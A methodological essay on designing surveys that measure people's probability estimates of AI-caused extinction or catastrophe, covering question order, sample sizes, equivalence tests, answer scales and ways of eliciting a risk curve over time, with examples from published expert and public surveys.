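- **D.** How likely is it that AI will have killed at least a tenth of humanity, possibly everyone, by the end of 2100?

The survey randomly assigns each respondent to one of the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA or DACB, and runs as follows:

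1. The first main question in the respondent's order.
2. The other three main questions, each after five or so questions on unrelated subjects such as health or shopping.
3. In random order: How likely is it that an earthquake will have killed at least 1,000 people in California by the end of 2050? At least 1,000 by the end of 2100? At least 10,000 by the end of 2100?
4. How likely is it that AI will have killed everyone within the next 24 years?
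5. Five more unrelated questions, followed by an exact repeat of the respondent's first main question.
6. Suppose AI has not killed everyone by the end of 2050. How likely is it to do so by the end of 2100?
7. If AI kills everyone by the end of 2050, does that also count as killing everyone by the end of 2100? Does it count as killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050? (Yes, no or not sure.)

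## Which sample sizes and answer scales can reveal a difference?

A good questionnaire can still miss a real difference if too few people answer it or the answer scale is too coarse to record what they think.

### How many people it takes

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Suppose a researcher expects a similar spread and wants to detect an average difference of 2 points between answers for "by 2050" and "by 2100". She wants 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, she has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

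For that, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. It takes 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that bad luck pulls the estimate below that line only one time in five. In a between-subject test, this gives:

people per group = 2 × 2.802² × SD² / difference² = 2 × 7.85 × 23² / 2² ≈ 2,080

Two groups therefore need about 4,150 people, and detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many.

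In a within-subject test, it no longer matters much that some people say 1% and others 60%. What matters is how much individual changes vary. If r is the correlation between people's two answers, then:

people in all = 2 × 2.802² × SD² × (1 − r) / difference²

| Correlation between the two answers | People needed to detect 2 points | Smallest difference that 1,000 people would reveal |
|---|---|---|
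| 0 | 2,080 | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1,040 | 2.0 points |
| 0.8 | 415 | 1.3 points |
| 0.9 | 210 | 0.9 points |
| 0.95 | 105 | 0.6 points |

Even if people's two answers are uncorrelated, the within-subject test needs half as many people, because everyone answers twice. The researcher has to guess the correlation, r, or run a pilot, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 50 people's answers correlate at 0.8, the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.67, which would require about 680 people, or as high as 0.88, which would require about 250. Carry-over can also change the difference being measured. If seeing both questions shrank it by a fifth, as happened on average in the political experiments of Jordan and colleagues, the required sample would rise from 415 people to about 650.

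The sample questionnaire above runs both tests at once, but the between-subject test needs far more respondents. The questionnaire splits first answers among four questions, so getting 2,080 people per question requires more than 8,000 respondents. With 1,000 respondents, each question gets 250 first answers, and a comparison of two questions can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

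### What a non-significant result leaves open

With 300 people per group, a survey would detect a real 2-point difference less than one time in five. Such a survey would probably show no significant difference whether or not people respond to the date, so that result can't count as evidence that they don't.

To argue that a difference is absent or negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence test. She first chooses a margin, the smallest difference she would consider important. She then tests in each direction, at a 5% error rate, whether the data rule out a true difference at least that large. If they do in both directions, she can say that any difference is smaller than the margin. In practice, she only has to check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

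The AI researchers' mean answers with and without the hundred-year limit differed by 1.8 points, with a 90% interval from about 0 to 3.6. The two wordings therefore count as equivalent with a margin of 4 points, but not with a margin of 2. Since the ordinary test also finds no significant difference, the survey was too small to decide whether the wordings differ or are equivalent to within 2 points.

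Equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary tests. If the true difference is zero and the margin is 2 points, 80% power requires about 2,270 people per group in a between-subject test, or about 450 people in total in a within-subject test with r = 0.8. A researcher who claims only that people respond too little can drop the test in the other direction and needs about 1,640 per group or 330 in total.

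### How much response is enough?

The margin is hard to set, and economists have disagreed about a similar question for years. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, point out that the standard scope test checks whether the response is statistically significant, not whether it is large enough. They found that the vast majority of studies that had run such tests, all but three, gave no way to assess the size of the response. They also argued that one prominent study had found a significant effect that was too small. Chapman and colleagues, who conducted that study, replied that the critics had misinterpreted it.

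Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argues that a response should be judged by its economic significance, meaning its size, as well as its statistical significance. Desvousges and his coauthors promote the add-up test, while Whitehead proposes scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the amount people offer to pay for each 1% change in the quantity. The elasticity was about 0.02 in the bird study and about 0.22 in the drinking water study. Both are far below 1, the value for a proportional response, but the second is roughly ten times the first.

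Elasticity is less useful for probabilities because they can't exceed 100%. Under a constant hazard, doubling the period multiplies a 15% chance by 1.85 but a 40% chance by only 1.6.

It would be better to base the margin on the respondents' own beliefs. Suppose the survey asks at the end when AI capable of killing everyone might first exist, and a third of respondents say not before 2050. If those people give extinction by 2100 an average probability of 15%, their answers for extinction by 2050 should be close to zero, so the overall average should be at least 5 points lower for 2050 than for 2100. The researcher could then set the margin at half of that, 2.5 points. Passing the equivalence test would show that people responded less than half as much as their timelines imply they should.

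Researchers should fix the rule for calculating the margin before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise a reader who dislikes the result can always say the margin was too wide or too narrow. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, was still answering the same opponents twelve years after their paper. He accepted one mistake they had found in an earlier comment and disputed eleven more.

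### Means, medians, log-odds and ordered pairs

AI risk answers are heavily skewed, with many zeros, many fives and tens, and a few very high numbers. The choice of statistic can therefore decide whether a difference shows up at all. Here are 100 imaginary respondents who each gave a probability of extinction by both dates:

| People | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% |
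| 25 | 1% | 2% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

Forty-five people give the later date a higher probability and nobody gives it a lower one. But the median is 5% for both dates, so reporting only medians would make this panel look completely insensitive to the time horizon.

The mean rises from 9.25% to 11.05%. In a within-subject test, that 1.8-point rise is about five standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a difference. In a between-subject test with 100 people per group, it is about three-quarters of one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. The 15 people who doubled their answer from 10% to 20% account for 1.5 of the 1.8 points, while the 25 who doubled theirs from 1% to 2% account for only 0.25.

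Log-odds give those 25 people much more weight, because going from 1% to 2% counts for nearly as much as going from 10% to 20%. But 0% has no finite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace it with a small positive number for the five people who went from 0% to 1%. If she uses 0.1%, the average rise in log-odds is 0.41. If she uses one in a million, the average rise is 0.76, nearly twice as large, even though the choice affects only five people's changes.

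The share of ordered pairs avoids both problems. Of the 100 pairs, 45 are ordered, 55 are tied and none is reversed, whatever number replaces zero. But like a count of violations, this share doesn't measure the size of each change. For a within-subject test, it seems best to report the three shares (with ties at zero counted separately) and the mean difference. A between-subject test has no pairs, so the researcher should report the mean and the shares of people above several thresholds chosen in advance. In this panel, 55% of people answer 2% or more for 2050 and 80% do so for 2100, a gap that would be detectable even with two groups of 100.

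### How many reversals chance produces

Nobody in that panel made a slip. Real answers contain random error, and this changes what a count of reversed pairs means.

Suppose a respondent believes the risk is the same for both dates, and each answer is that belief plus an error. If the two errors are independent and come from the same distribution, either answer is equally likely to be the higher one, so about half of the pairs that don't tie will be reversed by chance. A survey in which 30% of pairs are ordered, 30% are reversed and 40% are tied is therefore what one would expect if nobody responded to the date. It would be wrong to report that 30% of respondents were sensitive to horizon and another 30% were incoherent.

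When beliefs do rise, reversals become rarer, but they may not become rare. The table assumes bell-shaped errors and no rounding:

| True rise from 2050 to 2100 | Pairs reversed if the typical error is 3 points | Pairs reversed if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 32% | 44% |
| 5 points | 12% | 36% |
| 10 points | 1% | 24% |

A correlation of 0.8 implies an error of about 10 points when the standard deviation is 23 and everyone's belief rises by the same amount. So in the survey of 415 people, which has an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point rise, we should expect more than four in ten pairs to be reversed. The errors are probably small for people who answer 1% and large for people who answer 40%, which is another reason to estimate them from the repeated and reworded questions instead of assuming a figure.

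Ties also increase the sample size needed. Distinguishing a 60–40 split between ordered and reversed pairs from an even split, with 80% power, takes about 194 untied pairs. If 55% of respondents give tied answers, the survey needs about 430 people.

### Seven bins

Two answers sometimes tie mainly because the scale is too coarse to separate them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's views before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin hosted the talk, in which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares adapted the general extinction question from the survey of AI researchers, adding an assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Instead of typing a number, people chose one of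 seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

Of the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, 61% chose the same bin both times, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. If the changes had been random error, the 35 people who moved should have split about evenly, so the average answer surely did rise. (Whether the audience's beliefs rose as much is another matter, since people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel some pressure to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.)

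The 61% is much harder to interpret, because the analysis gives each answer the midpoint of its bin. Someone who went from 42% to 58% counts as unchanged, while someone who went from 59% to 61% counts as having risen by 20 points. Kestin and Soares warn that a one-bin shift could represent 5 points at the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle, but the actual change could be anything from a fraction of a point to almost 40.

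Bins were a reasonable choice for an audience answering on their phones, and this audience's median was in the 40–60% bin even before the talk. In most other groups, the same scale would work very poorly for testing sensitivity to severity or horizon. A person who gives 4% to the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.01% to extinction would have to choose "under 5%" for both, which would hide the difference. That bin's label, "very unlikely or impossible", also groups people who see a 1-in-25 chance with people who see none. In the imaginary panel above, 30 of the 45 rises would be missed because both answers would fall in the bottom bin. Detecting the other 15 would depend on which bin people chose for 20%, since it is the border between the 5–20% and 20–40% bins.

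There is evidence that coarse scales lose information, at least when good forecasters use them. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that in geopolitical forecasting, scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate, and that the most accurate forecasters lose the most accuracy. Her coauthor Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Researchers could check those forecasts against what happened. Nobody knows whether a member of the public who distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01% for AI extinction has any information to support the distinction.

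An answer box that accepts only whole percentages has a milder form of the same fault. Someone whose two estimates are 0.1% and 0.4% has to enter 0 both times. Allowing decimals removes that limit, but many people will still round to 1, 5 or 10 by habit, so an estimate that rises from 4% to 6% may be entered as 5% both times.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of an answer format on extinction estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month debate between specialists and superforecasters described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Alongside it, the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. Karger, the institute's research director, describes the effect in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters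 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

When asked in the ordinary way, the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The team then surveyed the same people again, showing them eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

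Extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI, so these medians also provide a crude test of sensitivity. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for AI-caused extinction on the percentage scale and 2 times on the new scale. The ratio barely changed even though both medians were far lower on the new scale, much as in the noise experiments. This is only suggestive, because medians don't show how each person answered. The statistic also has to suit the scale, because a researcher who subtracted 1 in 30 million from 1 in 15 million would get 0.000003 percentage points and might conclude that people saw no difference.

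It's unclear what caused the fall, because the examples and the format changed together and people were also answering for the second time. The examples may have taught people what small probabilities look like, or given them small numbers to copy. One example was the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. That is close to the median answer, which hints at copying. When the team later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that was left. Karger says they could be badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

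The format may also matter by itself. People see percentages in election forecasts and "1 in X" odds in lotteries, so the same risk may seem tiny as 0.1% and worrying as 1 in 1,000.

A crossed design would separate these causes. It randomly assigns new respondents to one of four versions, so that some see examples but answer in percentages and others answer "1 in X" without examples. The medians here are invented:

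| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% (1 in 20) | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 200 | 1 in 16 million |

With these results, changing only the format would divide the median by 10, and adding only the examples would divide it by 10,000. Together they would divide it by 100,000 if they worked independently, but they actually divide it by 800,000, so each would be strengthening the other's effect. A third variation should replace the rare examples with more common ones, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die, to test how much people follow whatever numbers they see. Each version should ask about both 2050 and 2100, because a format that lowers every answer equally doesn't affect whether people respond to the time horizon.

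### Do AI researchers mean something smaller when they write 5%?

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace doubts the experiment's suggestion that researchers who write 5% may mean something far smaller. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who thinks she has to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why she would enter 5. Many researchers also gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of those were failed attempts to write tiny numbers. Grace adds that the effect has been seen only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. If further thought favoured tiny probabilities, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should have given lower numbers than the rest, but they didn't.

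This is a good reply to the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but a less convincing one to the idea that people have no number in mind until they are asked for one. The public's median was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million, and rounding can't explain that either. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI extinction and then put the risk at about 15%. On a scale from 0 to 100, people may use 5% or 15% to mean "unlikely, but I take it seriously". As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the new format on superforecasters or experts, whose answers might well change less.

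Grace also concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, and rightly says that this would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. But it matters a good deal for a test of severity or horizon, because a percentage scale is most likely to hide differences in these respondents' answers.

None of this shows that lower answers are better. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. A researcher could test formats this way on many risks with known frequencies, although extinction caused by AI has no known frequency.

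The institute has planned similar work. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, notes that people usually ignore very small probabilities but give them too much weight once asked about them. Morris proposes checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, testing their accuracy in simulated worlds where the true probability is known, and asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning. A year later, Karger said that a large experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had data from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, he said, but he didn't know whether that would hold up. The institute does not seem to have published the results by early December 2026.

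### Choosing a scale

Until such results appear, the choice depends mostly on what each scale would hide.

| Scale | What it is good for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Typed percentage, decimals allowed | Most surveys, and comparison with earlier ones | Many zeros and round numbers; few people use the decimals |
| Typed "1 in X" | Risks below about 1% | Awkward above 10%; a larger X means a smaller risk, so slips look like order violations; no way to write zero |
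| Range first, then a number | Groups whose answers run from one in a million to 50% | An extra step for every question; the list of ranges suggests what is normal |
| Higher or lower than a known risk | People who are uncomfortable with numbers | Several questions for one rough estimate; answers may follow the examples |
| Wide bins | Quick polls of an audience | Hides most of the differences that these tests look for |

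Stan Pinsent suggested the third of these in a comment on the institute's plans. The respondent first picks a range for the chance, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrows it down.

For the sample questionnaire, typed percentages with decimals are still the best default, because they keep the answers comparable with existing surveys and don't suggest numbers to respondents. The researcher should add a follow-up after all the other AI questions for respondents who entered 1% or less for both dates. They would see their two answers again and say whether they think the chance is the same by 2050 as by 2100, or higher by 2100. This takes a few seconds and picks up differences too small for people to type. It also makes the comparison obvious to respondents, so the answers belong with the within-subject results and can't solve the problem of a between-subject test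 in which half of each group typed 0.

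## How can a survey elicit a whole probability curve over time?

A respondent's estimates for two dates can show whether she adds any risk between them, but not when she thinks the danger peaks or whether she thinks it ever passes. Finding that out requires enough answers to trace her cumulative probability curve, and a survey can ask for them in at least four ways.

Imagine a respondent called Irene, who takes a survey at the end of 2026. She thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2035, 6% by the end of 2050 and 9% by the end of 2100. She puts the chance that it ever happens at 10%.

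| Method | What the survey asks | Irene's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at fixed dates | How likely by the end of 2035? 2050? 2100? Ever? | 2%, 6%, 9%, 10% |
| Dates at fixed probabilities | In which year does the chance reach 1%? 5%? 20%? | 2031, 2047, never |
| A hazard for each period | How likely by the end of 2035? If not by then, by the end of 2050? If not by then, by the end of 2100? If not by then, ever? | 2%, 4.1%, 3.2%, 1.1% |
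| Overall probability, then timing | How likely ever? If it does happen, by which year is it 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened? | 10%, then 2037, 2047 and 2075 |

All four rows describe the same curve, assuming that Irene spreads the risk evenly over the years within each period.

### From curve to hazard and back

Two neighbouring points on the curve give the hazard for the period between them:

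hazard = (probability by the end − probability by the start) / (1 − probability by the start)

For Irene's second period, this gives (0.06 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 4.1%. To get back to the curve, one multiplies the chances of coming through each period safely:

probability by the end of 2100 = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.041) × (1 − 0.032) ≈ 9%

Periods of different lengths are hard to compare, so it helps to convert each hazard into a yearly risk:

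yearly risk = 1 − (1 − hazard)^(1 / number of years)

Irene's yearly risk is 0.22% up to 2035, 0.28% from 2036 to 2050 and 0.06% from 2051 to 2100. Her hazards for the second and third periods are similar, at 4.1% and 3.2%, but the third period is more than three times as long, so she rates a year in the 2040s as about four times as dangerous as a year in the 2070s.

(Strictly, these hazards assume only that AI has not killed everyone yet. A question that begins "if people are still alive in 2050" also rules out extinction from other causes, which makes little difference unless those causes are likely.)

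The fourth method needs only multiplication. A quarter of Irene's 10% is 2.5%, so her curve passes through 2.5% in 2037, 5% in 2047 and 7.5% in 2075.

### What the same number in every box would mean

A respondent who isn't thinking about time produces very different curves under different methods. Suppose she writes 5% in every box. If the survey asks for the probability by fixed dates, her curve is flat after 2035. If it asks for hazards, her curve rises from 5% by 2035 to 9.75% by 2050 and 14.3% by 2100, so she looks sensitive to the horizon. How sensitive she looks depends on the number of periods the researcher chooses, and dividing the time to 2100 into ten would bring her total to 40%. If the survey asks for the year by which each probability is reached and she writes the same year every time, her curve is a vertical step, with all the risk in that year.

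Hazards between 0 and 100% can't produce a falling curve, so they can't reveal an order violation either. A researcher who wants to test respondents should therefore ask for probabilities at fixed dates first and use hazards as a follow-up, as in the sample questionnaire.

The fourth method separates whether the event will happen from when, which is useful if people's relative judgments are steadier than their absolute ones. But it doesn't test whether the overall probability responds to the time horizon. Someone who would say 10% whether the question read "by 2050" or "ever" will produce a sensible-looking curve in both cases. Randomly assigning half the respondents to each wording would reveal this insensitivity.

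### Room for "never"

Surveys about AI milestones often ask for the years by which an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Irene couldn't answer such a question about extinction because her curve levels off at 10% and never reaches 50% or 90%. To record her view, a survey would need to include lower probabilities and a box marked "never".

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. Some respondents had to give years for fixed probabilities and could not choose "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made their forecasts too early. On a separate question, the median probability that such a system would never exist was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. For anyone who gives "never" more than 10%, there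 is no year by which the probability reaches 90%, so most members of the public who had to name one probably had no accurate answer to give.

The same problem affects the curves that analysts fit afterwards. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, and the later surveys in the series did the same. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale, and always rises towards 100% over time. That is defensible for a technology that everyone expects to exist some day, but applied to extinction, it assumes that every respondent is certain it will happen and unsure only when.

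The simplest gamma curve has a constant yearly risk. If it passes through Irene's 9% by 2100, it gives 1.1% by 2035 and 3% by 2050, about half of what she said. It then climbs to 50% by about 2570, although she thinks the chance will never exceed 10%. Other gamma curves can match two of her answers, but they also eventually approach 100%.

Even for AI milestones, a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. One respondent to the 2023 survey gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but Adamczewski found that the curve fitted to their answers gave it 99.98%. This happened partly because the fitting rule treats an error of 5 percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%. He recommends flexible curves that pass through all three answers, though he found that switching to them barely changed the aggregate forecast.

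The remedy for extinction is to model the two parts separately:

probability by a given date = probability that it ever happens × probability that it has happened by then, if it ever does

The second factor does rise to 100%, so a gamma curve is acceptable for it. Medical statisticians use the same construction, called a cure model, when some patients will never relapse.

A curve that levels off below 100% also implies that the yearly risk eventually drops almost to nothing. Even a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 63% over a thousand years if it never falls. Someone who says "10%, ever" is therefore assuming such a drop, perhaps because they expect that humanity will eventually either learn to control AI or fail to. Many respondents have probably never noticed that they are making this assumption.

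### Thirty-four years or seventeen

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues call fixed-year and fixed-probability questions logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same curve, but respondents' answers differed depending on which type they were asked. This difference appeared again in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years, and others for the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

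Changing the format of the question moved the combined forecast by 17 years. That is more than the forecast for the same milestone moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it became 13 years earlier over a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show that curve fitting did not create the gap:

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median answer, fixed probabilities | Median answer, fixed years |
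|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

The two sets of medians share only one date, 20 years, at which people answering with years put the chance at 50% and people answering with probabilities put it at 30%.

The cause is unclear. People may adjust too little from one question to the next, which would bunch the probabilities together when the years are fixed and the years together when the probabilities are fixed. That would explain why the fixed-probability curve is steeper, but not why its 10% point also comes earlier. The missing "never" could contribute, as could the mention of a date 40 years away, which only one group saw. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and give both equal weight.

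The effect isn't universal. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the date at which people's curves reached 50%, but the far ends of the curves did differ. AI researchers asked about the year 2100 gave a median probability of 70%, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100. We would expect this pattern if the second group had wanted to say "maybe never".

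Researchers surveying extinction risk should avoid comparing a probability from one format with a date from the other, because the effect of changing the format could easily be mistaken for a response to the horizon, or hide a real one.

### A catastrophe curve from the LEAP panel

The most detailed recent estimates at several dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, answered at least one of the first three surveys. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

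The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists answered for two scenarios: a rapid one, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and a slow one, in which it is only a capable assistant.

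The hazards and yearly risks in this table are calculated from those medians, taking "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year.

| Period | Rapid: median by the end | Hazard | Yearly risk | Slow: median by the end | Hazard | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.22% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5% | 4.0% | 0.21% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.11% | 2% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

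If the yearly risk up to 2030 in the rapid scenario stayed constant, the probability would be 5.3% by 2050 and about 15% by 2100. The experts' median of 5% for 2050 almost matches this, and their median of 10% for 2100 implies that the yearly risk roughly halves after 2050. This is good evidence that the group's answers respond to the time horizon, but probably not that they would do so unprompted, since LEAP questions of this type list several dates together.

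In the rapid scenario, the medians imply that a year in the late 2020s is as dangerous as a year in the 2030s. This is a little odd, because AI that can outdo the best humans presumably arrives towards the end of the first period, so one might expect the later years to be more dangerous. Perhaps the experts expect society to adapt quickly, or perhaps many of them used 1% as a convenient small number for 2030.

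Hazards also qualify the institute's headline claim that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is about twelve, because almost none of the slow scenario's risk falls before then.

### Whose curve is it?

It would be a mistake to say that the typical expert thinks the yearly risk halves after 2050. Each median may come from a different person. Consider a panel of three:

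| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard, 2031 to 2050 | Hazard, 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Second expert | 1% | 30% | 60% | 29% | 43% |
| Third expert | 4% | 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The median probabilities are the same as LEAP's, and they imply hazards of 4.0% for the first period and 5.3% for the second. But the medians of the experts' individual hazards are 1.0% and 9.5%. None of the three experts gave the curve that the median probabilities form. One expert's curve was flat after 2050, which the medians don't show.

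If no respondent's probability curve falls over time, the series of medians can't fall either, but it may not match any single respondent's curve.

Averaging the probabilities has a different drawback. The average curve is what someone would believe if she gave each panelist an equal chance of being right, but its shape is misleading. Suppose half a panel thinks the yearly risk is a constant 0.1%, and the other half thinks it is a constant 2%. The average curve implies a 21% risk over the first 25 years and, if nothing happens in that time, a 17% risk over the next 25, although every panelist thinks the risk is constant. The implied risk falls because, as with the possibly brittle Syrian regime, surviving the first period is evidence that the lower estimate is right.

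The solution is to calculate each respondent's hazards before summarising them. The institute did something similar with another Wave 9 question, working out each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk before taking the median. Individual hazards would show how many experts think the danger peaks before 2050 and how many gave flat answers.

### From "if it happens" to a curve

Wave 9 also used the fourth method. It asked experts for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%. Assuming such an event does occur, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

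Multiplying the two parts gives a curve, provided that "if it occurs" means "if it occurs by 2050":

| By the end of | If it happens by 2050 | Overall probability | Yearly risk since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| 2035 | 50% | 31% | 4.9% |
| 2050 | 100% | 62% | 3.9% |

The yearly risk stays between 3% and 5% throughout, so this too is a curve on which time matters. (It comes from multiplying medians, so it needs the same warning as the catastrophe curve. The first yearly figure runs from mid-2026.)

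After the multiplication, the probability of a major harm event is 31% by 2035 and reaches 50% only in about 2044. Showing these figures also guards against the common misreading of "half by 2035" to mean that experts see a 50% chance of such an event by that year.

The same thing happened in the previous wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises one result as a median forecast that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2050. But the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance of this by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. The curve therefore crosses 50% in about 2057, the date by which experts think its arrival is more likely than not.

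In another Wave 9 question, experts gave dates for fixed probabilities. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. These dates do not give a complete curve, because a respondent who sees a 30% chance that this never happens has no 75% date to give.

### How flat are people's curves on other subjects?

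Long-range forecasts about world politics are a useful comparison because they were about specific dates, some of which have passed. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts that small groups of specialists and other well-educated people made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts were about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

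On average, the forecasts rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years, and by another 8 points between 10 and 25. But most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk would imply. For example, with a 10% chance in each five-year period, the probability should reach 19% after 10 years and 41% after 25.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people start from their first number and adjust too little. They also suggest that forecasters may judge how strongly a regime is disposed to build a bomb, turn that impression into a number, and reuse the number for later dates, because a disposition isn't tied to a particular time. Someone who thinks of AI as "fairly dangerous" might do the same, even without fearing it.

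Alternatively, the forecasters may have expected the risk to fall. Tetlock and colleagues reject this for border changes because the risk did not fall between 1997 and 2022. That seems a little unfair, since nobody in 1997 could have known that. The answer scale may also have produced many of the flat curves. It rose in steps of 10 points and the researchers told people to round smaller chances down, so 65% of all answers were zero.

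The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within periods of up to 100 years. Of these questions, this one is probably the most similar to a question about AI catastrophe.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts (11 people) | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant risk, starting from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
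| Everyone else (23 people) | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk, starting from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The two groups' average estimates are nearly the same for 100 years, but the non-experts' average for 10 years is more than twice the experts', so a survey that asked about only one period would have missed either the agreement or the difference. The experts' 100-year average is what their 10-year average implies if the risk stays constant, while the non-experts' is far lower than theirs implies. Some of that shortfall could come from averaging people who disagree, as with the panel divided between 0.1% and 2%.

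Unlike any of these questions, questions about one's own survival can be checked against life tables, which show death rates for people in general. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of people over 50, asks respondents for their chances of living to 75 and to 85. The later age is the narrower event here, since nobody reaches 85 without reaching 75. Someone who answers 50% to both obeys the order rule, but her answers imply that she has no chance of dying between those birthdays. More than a third of Americans who reach 75 die within the next ten years, so her answers are coherent but almost certainly wrong. Nobody can yet say that about a respondent who gives the same probability of AI extinction for two dates. Including these two survival questions in an AI survey would show whether a respondent who ignores dates for AI also ignores them for her own life.

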